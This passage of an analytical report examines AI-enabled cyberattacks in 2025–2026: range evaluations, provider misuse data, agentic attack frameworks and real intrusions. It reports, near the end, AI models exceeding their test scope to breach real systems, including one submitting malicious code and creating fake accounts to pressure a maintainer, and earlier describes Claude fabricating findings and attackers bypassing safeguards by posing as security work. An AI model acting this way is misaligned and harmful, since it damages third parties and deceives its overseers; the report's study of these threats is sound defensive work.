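Other conditions held the models back. Zero Energy had no real users to trick and no neglected old systems to exploit, and the models had no internet access. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could also have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability, but they could do worse against a company that responds to attacks.

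### Exploiting a flaw and finding one

Epoch AI's review of Mythos shows why models need separate tests for finding flaws and exploiting them. The review combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, and most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

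The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, shortly after some of them began using Mythos Preview to check their own software. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model usage to that effort, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched the same code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but its clearest advantages over earlier models were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

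The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models without a scaffold, partly on finding vulnerabilities in compiled software without the source code. Nearly all of them found a flaw that the testers had planted, but nine leading models all scored zero on a genuine unseen flaw in a large, widely used library. One model analysed the vulnerable component correctly but decided that it was safe.

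Booz Allen's account of the zero result is inconsistent, because the firm also reports that Anthropic's leading models spotted the flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web interprets the zero as applying to the formal score, not to every attempt. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting AI attacks, but that gives it little reason to understate what the models can do.

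Models have also found many previously unknown flaws, called zero-days. According to CSIS, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, including one in a popular database system. One of Liu and colleagues' AI systems found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a program for generating images, although the researchers weren't looking for new flaws in it.

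These successes are compatible with Booz Allen's zero result. Booz Allen tested whether a model could find one particular flaw, while the other results are totals of flaws found across many programs, usually without a count of the searches that failed. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw in any given program, it would find about 50 flaws in 500 programs. But if nine such models each looked for the same flaw, and their chances were independent, all nine would fail about 39% of the time. The models in Booz Allen's test probably had even lower chances because they lacked a scaffold and source code.

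The total number of flaws matters most to an attacker who is willing to break into any target. An attacker who needs to get into one well-maintained system faces a situation closer to Booz Allen's test, and has less reason to expect success.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI ran the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Attackers have to get around such safeguards in a closed model but can remove them from an open-weight model, so it matters how soon open-weight models reach the same level of capability.

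In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On puzzles and other narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a multi-step test, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

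In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI used its own index and a different model, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Refusals gave little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

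If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. This projection is based on a short record, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Open-weight models are already useful for some serious attacks. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so even people who installed every update immediately would have been exposed. The fixes pointed to the flaws, so the model didn't have to discover them.

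### What a range score predicts about real networks

A high score on a range is good evidence that an AI system can plan and complete a long attack under similar conditions. The score reflects both the model and its scaffold. In Booz Allen's test, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 points without a scaffold, against 80 for Mythos, but came close to Mythos's score when the firm added one. A low score for a model tested without a scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

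Ranges also give a rough idea of costs. At $168 per attempt, an attacker who gains $20,000 from each success would break even if 0.84% of attempts succeeded. But the $168 covers only the model, and success rates on a range may not match those against real companies.

The biggest unknown is how much detection would hinder these attacks. AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. Liu and colleagues included decoy machines and monitoring in some of their networks, and found that AI systems triggered the decoys and left warning signs. Booz Allen describes its own network as defended, but Mythos took control of it from outside without any credentials. No other model did so. How much detection helps also depends on how quickly defenders act. The US agency in the GeoServer case took about three weeks to notice its intruders, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median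 run would have ended on the first day. A company that investigates alerts within an hour would have many chances to interrupt the same attack.

Real networks can also be easier to enter than a hardened range. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases through basic means such as exposed credentials. A larger network gives an intruder more to search through, but it also has more forgotten accounts and unpatched machines.

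Nobody can predict from a range score how many people will attack, or whether they will need the skills that a hard range tests. Martin reported that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described in November exploited no new weaknesses.

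## What do AI companies' own records show about attackers?

Companies that run closed models can see what some attackers ask those models to do, which tests of the models' abilities can't show. Anthropic has published the most detail. Most of the attackers it has analysed used its model, Claude, to prepare attacks, mainly by writing malware and making it harder to detect. Only a few used it to move through a victim's network.

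### What a provider can see

A provider can record a user's requests and the model's replies. When the model works as an agent, the provider can also record its tool calls (instructions to other programs, such as a network scanner) and their results. An agent that breaks into a network therefore leaves a much fuller record than a chatbot that drafts a phishing email. Investigators can also link accounts to a single group when they share tools, targets or infrastructure.

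AI companies seldom learn what happened to the victim. If a criminal copies malware out of a conversation and uses it a month later, the company's record ends with the finished code. Attackers also divide their work between companies, so each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who may use different models at different points in an operation.

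Some attackers hide their activity by using stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the requests blended in with the real owners' traffic.

Company records also leave out attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Their share may be growing, since the NCSC links cheaper AI-assisted attacks partly to these models.

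### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities.

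The operators built software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, assigned them to separate copies of Claude and tracked progress. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, and the operators developed little malware of their own. They got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the attack as legitimate security work.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
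| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | Found the flaw, then wrote, tested and used an exploit (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected logins and tested where they worked | Reviewed the logins and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
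| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times Claude carried out several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. It also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen material instead of explaining things to a reader.

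The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. If people supplied 10–20% of the effort, and their time was the only limit, the same people could do 5–10 times as much with Claude as without it. The times in the table imply a larger gain, because an operator who spends 10 minutes reviewing a four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once.

In practice the operators had more to do, because they had to check everything Claude reported. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may be smaller now, since the models that took over AISI's hardened network in late 2026 are about a year newer and had to recover a password to prove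 they had succeeded.

Anthropic described the campaign as a clear escalation from a case it had reported a few months earlier, in which people directed the intrusions throughout. But the campaign is weak evidence that AI turns beginners into capable attackers, because the group behind it, GTG-1002, was well resourced and professionally organised. Anthropic's report on the campaign contained no indicators of compromise, and critics complained that it gave defenders little they could use.

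### A year of banned accounts

One campaign is weak evidence of what most attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the MITRE framework. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

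| What attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | about 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

These figures partly reflect what Anthropic sells. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a coding tool, which helps explain why so many were writing software. The reconnaissance and phishing that CSIS emphasised leave more evidence for the targets to find.

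Guru and colleagues also found that attackers became more dangerous during the year. They rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Attackers' techniques shifted slightly towards work inside networks. Attempts to list a network's user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

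### How the risk score works

Anthropic designed its own risk score, which runs from 0 to 100:

risk = threat (0–35) + model contribution (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. The model's contribution depends on how far Claude could enable the harm, and agentic coding tools and direct access by software get the most points. Anthropic calls this part "vulnerability", but it doesn't refer to software flaws. Impact covers the actual or potential consequences.

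Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, because an attack fails if any necessary one is missing. Anthropic adds them to find accounts that deserve attention, including those whose attacks are still incomplete. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent has built working malware, but investigators have found no victim. With invented scores of 30 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 60. The drawback of adding is that the total doesn't predict success, so an attacker who scores 60 isn't necessarily twice as likely to harm someone as one who scores 30.

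The score correlates only weakly with the number of techniques an attacker used (r = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). Technical skill correlates about as weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Movement inside a network was the strongest marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from how the score is assigned, since investigators who assess potential consequences are likely to rate someone inside a network above someone still writing code.

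### What the MITRE framework could not record

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but its list of techniques looks ordinary. It used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics then in the framework. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

GTG-1002 differed in how it combined its techniques. Its scaffold let Claude carry out a step, interpret the result and choose the next one. According to Guru and colleagues, the framework had no entries for an AI system linking the stages of an attack by itself, deciding in real time where to go next, or acting without human intervention. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, but those categories describe individual actions. The list of categories could therefore be the same whether an intrusion took a team a month or an agent a night.

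This gap matters more to Anthropic than to most defenders. A provider can see whether a model or a person chose the next step, but a victim sees the same stolen login either way and usually has to infer which it was from the attacker's speed. Still, a record of speed and autonomy would help companies judge how fast they need to respond. Guru and colleagues used version 18 of the framework and reported that Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE. Version 20 has since added some AI-related techniques.

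### How much the rise in risk proves

Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because it knew enough about their activity to identify the techniques they used. This probably favours people who used Claude heavily, and it leaves out everyone who avoided detection, so the 69% figure describes these accounts rather than attackers in general. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a changing share within a selected group can't establish that.

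Better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 50% of the low-risk attackers and 25% of the higher-risk ones in the first half, a third of the accounts it caught would be higher-risk. If it caught 50% of the low-risk attackers and 64% of the higher-risk ones in the second half, that share would rise to 56% without any change in the attackers.

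Better detection could explain the whole rise only if detection of higher-risk attackers had improved about two and a half times relative to detection of the rest. That would be a large improvement, but better detection probably explains some of the rise, because the second half of the study began at about the time Anthropic discovered GTG-1002. The company responded by improving its detection of cyberattacks and developing early-warning systems for autonomous ones. However, the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, which counts against the idea that investigators simply recorded more about each attacker.

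Another problem with the score is that Claude itself grades the attackers' technical skill. When Guru and colleagues removed that grade, the ranking of accounts hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. They also found no significant difference in risk between people who used the chatbot, the coding agent and direct software access, so a shift towards agentic tools probably didn't cause the rise. Neither check shows that accounts with high scores did more damage, which Anthropic mostly can't observe.

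### How the method spread

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic selected them as its most notable and novel cases and cautions that they are not typical. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Some attackers used agentic offensive frameworks such as PentAGI, so they didn't have to build a scaffold.

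The activist hacker with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14. This case is better evidence of uplift than GTG-1002, because one person ran a campaign that Anthropic believes would have needed a team until recently. But Anthropic can't know what the same person would have achieved without AI.

A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. File fingerprints were already the easiest indicators for attackers to change, and automated rebuilding makes them even less useful to defenders.

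People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so the AI's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm an attack does.

Anthropic found no entirely new kinds of attack, but some groups found new vulnerabilities. The activist hacker exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents search a major security product for zero-days and confirmed several in its own laboratory. None of the intrusions involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases are a poor guide to what attackers could do with the best AI available.

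### OpenAI's and Microsoft's records

OpenAI's reports contain less comparable data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that by October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years, but that total includes scams and influence operations as well as cyberattacks. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI saw no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities, which fits Anthropic's observation that the methods are familiar. However, this finding does not show whether the models made attacks faster or more common, and it predates OpenAI's much stronger models of 2026.

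OpenAI has since written mostly about other kinds of misuse. The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mainly concern scams and influence operations, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. This doesn't show that fewer attackers use ChatGPT for intrusions, because OpenAI can choose which cases to publish.

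Microsoft (2026) reports processing more than 165 trillion security signals a day, including signs of malware, phishing and suspicious logins. Because it sees attacks from the victim's side, Microsoft can often tell what an attacker did, but it usually has to infer whether an AI model helped.

Microsoft concluded in its annual report, published in October, that AI had cut the time attackers need to steal data, find logins and move between machines from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). Anthropic found that only 6.5% of accounts used Claude to move through networks, but the two findings are compatible because Microsoft was describing what AI makes possible, not the average attack.

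Attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the incidents in Microsoft's data, up from 7% a year earlier, and Microsoft considers AI a likely contributor. But other forms of social engineering fell from 15% to 7%, so the two categories combined rose only from 22% to 30%, and part of the jump in phishing could come from how Microsoft classified incidents. Attackers also exploited public-facing applications in 24% of incidents, up from 15%. This fits the expectation that AI helps attackers find and use software flaws, but doesn't prove it.

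Microsoft considers autonomous attacks rare. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said that attacks typically still had a person in the loop. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that the first autonomous attacks had appeared in July, but that there was still little AI-orchestrated activity and people still directed most complex intrusions.

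Anthropic, by contrast, found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its September report. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic described selected cases among people who already used its model, while Microsoft looked at attacks of every kind. Microsoft's finding is therefore the better guide to how common such AI-run attacks are. Microsoft also sells AI-based security products, so it has little commercial reason to play these attacks down.

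## What have investigators found in real AI-enabled intrusions?

Since September 2026, investigators in several countries have described intrusions that AI agents largely carried out. The agents mostly used familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but they worked very fast. Responders often can't be sure how much of an attack an agent carried out, because they have to infer AI use from what the attacker leaves behind.

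### How responders infer that an attacker used AI

| Clue | Why it suggests AI | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An agent can try something, fail and adapt within seconds | Ordinary scripts are fast too |
| Comments and style in code | Language models often explain their code more than attackers do | A model may have written the code without finding the flaw or running the attack |
| Leftover configuration files | They can name a model or hold the keys for using one | The attacker may have set up the tool and not used it in this attack |
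| The attacker's own server | It can hold an offensive framework next to stolen data | It reveals what the attacker had, but not who or what took each step |

Traces of AI in an exploit's code are good evidence that a model helped write it, but much weaker evidence that the model found the flaw. In a case from May 2026, Google found a zero-day exploit that a well-known cybercrime group planned to use against many victims. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that traces in the code "proved AI was heavily involved". Google was more careful in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, writing only that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. Such traces will become less useful as more programmers, including criminals, write all their code with AI.

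Speed is a better clue that an intruder is using an AI agent when the intruder also adapts. A script repeats fixed steps quickly, but it usually fails when something unexpected happens. An intruder who changes approach within seconds of each failure, on several machines at once, is more likely to be using an agent, although a well-prepared human team could produce a similar pattern.

Investigators can also miss an attacker's use of AI. Italy's national incident response team warned in November that an agent's individual actions look like normal traffic, so detection depends on the traffic's source, frequency, volume and order. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked several campaigns for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found that the agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Attackers who remove those traces may not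 be counted, so the known cases probably over-represent careless attackers whose tools leave obvious evidence.

### From record patching to a rise in attacks

In early September 2026, fixes for software vulnerabilities were increasing much faster than attacks exploiting them. Microsoft fixed 974 vulnerabilities in its monthly release, up from about 620 in August and 570 in July, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft patches a record 974 flaws, and two are already under attack*. Much of the industry credited AI for the increase. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, reviewed the release and expected AI to keep finding flaws, but he had not seen "a correlating spike in active exploits – yet", according to Security Affairs' *Microsoft’s Biggest Patch Tuesday* (2026).

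Others expected the spike soon. More than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had just warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attackers would begin to exploit flaws before anyone could fix them. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that AI can work backwards from a fix to an exploit, and concluded in *Microsoft's Patching* (2026) that users now had to install updates immediately.

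On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that there had been a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers' agents probed many organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency as saying that some services went down and that the attackers gained a foothold in other systems, which they used for more agent-driven activity or, in some cases, to work by hand.

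Childs and the NCSC may both be right, because they were describing different months and different weaknesses. Childs looked at attacks on catalogued software flaws. The attackers the NCSC described exploited login keys that programmers had left in code repositories, missing or default authentication, badly configured systems, and weaknesses in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Many of these are mistakes made by a single organisation, so they don't appear in a count of software flaws and Microsoft can't patch them.

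This also explains how the NCSC could report a marked rise while finding that none of the weaknesses were new. A key left in a public repository three years ago was always usable, but few attackers had the patience to look for it. According to the NCSC, an agent can now find such a key in minutes.

### ARTEX and the other frameworks

The NCSC links the rise largely to agentic offensive frameworks. Of these, ARTEX drew the most attention in November. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI warned in a 13 November alert that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare and energy. According to Martin, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

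Attackers have many alternatives to ARTEX. The NCSC also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, and Google saw attackers use CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) contains advice from Google and its incident response unit, Mandiant, on defending against the whole class of tools. Some attackers have built their own tools, including a group with links to China that probably intends to use its framework for espionage.

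The NCSC says the frameworks have four advantages over a human attacker without them: they work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. But they use common tools that a typical attacker could already get. A framework therefore adds little to what an expert can do in one intrusion. It helps attackers more if they could not have chained the steps together themselves, or had time for only one victim.

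For now the frameworks are also easy to detect. Google's analysts write that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the NCSC calls them noisy. Google expects attacks to become stealthier as the tools improve, while the NCSC warns only that this could happen if future frameworks prioritise stealth.

### The system Google calls exploit_agent

Google's strongest evidence of an autonomous attack came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a set of cooperating AI agents, which Google calls exploit_agent, on that server. The agents used several language models, some from leading AI companies and some run locally.

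The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a fix. Without human help, it works out which flaw the fix removes, then writes an exploit and runs it. It therefore takes advantage of the patch gap, a danger Schneier had described two months earlier.

The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, planting web shells and removing rival attackers' web shells. The victims' data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the language model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot". Google did not name a group or a state. The comments suggest that a Russian speaker worked on the system, but they are weak evidence of who ordered the attacks, and anyone who expects investigators to find a server can plant such comments.

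Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believes AI ran the attack from end to end. Otto and Markovic both quote a narrower claim from the report itself, that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without a human in the loop for the first time. People still built the system, supplied its keys and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. The server also held ordinary attack scripts, so investigators can't tell from its contents alone how much of the stolen data came from the automated exploits.

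Even the narrower claim matters because, in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, a person still reviewed the findings and approved each exploitation. If exploit_agent worked as Google describes, its operators had removed that human check for known flaws in web software.

The method often fails, at least when less capable attackers use it. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. They still took up defenders' time, because someone has to test an exploit before dismissing it. Real attacks also followed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion at a European government entity through the PHP flaws, with signs of agentic AI use. The intruders reached password hashes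 (scrambled passwords) and the secrets used in the entity's second login step.

### What the zero-day count measures

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and 8 a month in 2025. These figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a wider analysis of vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. Most of the numbers below come from Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly figures are totals divided by the number of months, and the row for known flaws is correct only if Google's totals include its zero-days.

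| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Total per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Already known flaws per month | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |
| Flaws that Google rates high-risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Exploitation had therefore already risen by about two thirds when Childs wrote that he saw no matching spike. It had risen more slowly than disclosures, which more than doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months.

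Known flaws account for a little more than half of the increase in the table. This fits Google's assessment in September, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*, that attackers were quickly weaponising high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google said they might be using AI to do so.

August was unusual even for 2026. If Markovic's average of 11 zero-days a month is right, and it includes August, the other seven months averaged only about 9.4. That is not far above 2025, so most of the year's increase came in one month. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time. A month like August is more likely than that, because one group can use several zero-days in a single campaign, so they are not independent.

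We can learn little about AI's role from the count, because it includes zero-days whether a person or a model discovered them. Public records have no standard tag for AI discovery, and even when investigators know that AI found a flaw, it may have been the defenders' AI. For example, an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days after the flaw was published, and five more groups were within seven days, but this timing doesn't establish that any of them used AI.

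Google's zero-day count also depends on how many attacks defenders detect. Defenders who use AI to examine their logs may recognise zero-day attacks that they would have missed in 2025, which would raise the total even if attackers did nothing differently. The count leaves out exploit_agent, the clearest known case of automated exploitation, because that system attacks flaws that already have a fix.

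### An internet provider breached within minutes

Microsoft investigated the best documented intrusion of the autumn, at an internet service provider it did not name. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker started on a Linux server running a custom web application and found database login details. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the attacker was querying subscriber records, including names, addresses, telephone numbers and connection locations. The attacker also planted web shells on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes.

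The attacker collected data, spread to other servers and set up communications at the same time. When one approach failed, the attacker changed the account, port, tool or route and tried again. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the attacker found a machine with different network access and built an internal relay within minutes. Microsoft considered the techniques largely familiar.

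Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the internet address that the compromised servers contacted also hosted a control panel for that framework. This is strong evidence that the attacker had the framework, but Microsoft states that it doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work. The seven minutes are counted from the first recovered command, and earlier activity may have left no record.

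The speed matters however the work was divided. The federal agency in the GeoServer case took about three weeks to notice the intruders. At the internet provider, even a team that responded to an alert within half an hour would have been too late to protect the subscriber records.

Over the following month, the attacker replaced the CyberStrikeAI panel with Hounded, a modified copy of ARTEX, on the same infrastructure. The company that owns CyberStrikeAI discontinued the open-source tool in late November because of its abuse, but by then this attacker had an alternative.

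The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal case from September that was just as fast, but on a larger scale. An attacker used several cooperating agents to steal thousands of logins from other organisations for money in under six hours. Even 2,000 logins in six hours would be more than five a minute. Thousands of stolen logins doesn't mean thousands of victims, however, because many can come from one organisation and some may not work.

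### Switzerland, Italy and the European Commission

Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in late November, and four of them succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The victims also included small and medium-sized companies. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

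The Swiss figure of four successes in five attempts does not measure how often such attacks succeed. The organisations came forward voluntarily, and a company is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The agency's count also changed within days. In its first notice, on 24 November, it said that the agents had compromised the victims' systems in every case known so far. Two days later its director gave the figure of four out of five, and neither statement explains the difference. Most likely a fifth, unsuccessful case was reported in between, but that is a guess.

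The Swiss agency named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of such tools but did not say they were used in the five cases. It also reported that the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online had nearly doubled since October. That figure includes tools whether or not anyone uses them, so it does not show that attacks have increased.

Italy's incident response team reported larger-scale intrusions the same week. In cases it observed directly, agents broke into many systems within a few hours by combining software flaws, configuration errors and stolen logins. These cases are closer than the Swiss ones to the cheap, parallel attacks some researchers had predicted, although the Italian account gives no total.

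The most prominent victim is the European Commission. Martin writes that ARTEX was reportedly behind an incident that compromised the Commission in October. "Reportedly" leaves open what investigators found and how much of the intrusion the framework carried out. The incident could be the same as the PHP intrusion at a European government entity, so it isn't safe to count them as two.

### DWP and Binance

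Some attacks have become associated with AI on much less evidence. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, identified a cyber incident and took some online services offline as a precaution. Its statement gives no cause and doesn't mention AI. Readers might connect the incident with AI because Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, listed the statement in the same weekly summary as the agency's warning about agents, and the NCSC had just reported that attacks involving agents were causing downtime. But the DWP chose to take its services down, and investigators haven't yet published enough to show whether AI was involved.

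Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. Binance's investigation, which Futurism described the same month, found that the thieves had prepared for months, partly through sham job interviews, and had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to valuable systems, but it is poor evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, and the loss should not count towards the damage done by AI-enabled hackers.

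### Models that reached real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real systems with no human attacker involved. Their developers or outside evaluators were testing how well they could hack, and the models went beyond the test. Otto, who edits CyberScoop, mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, The Record reported. California is suing OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer, according to a CyberScoop headline.

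In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI describes its own July incident, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and it reports that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

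The evidence for these incidents is better than for the others because the testers had records of what the model did. Nobody had to infer AI use from the speed of the attack or comments in the code. These incidents leave little doubt that current models can get into real companies' systems.

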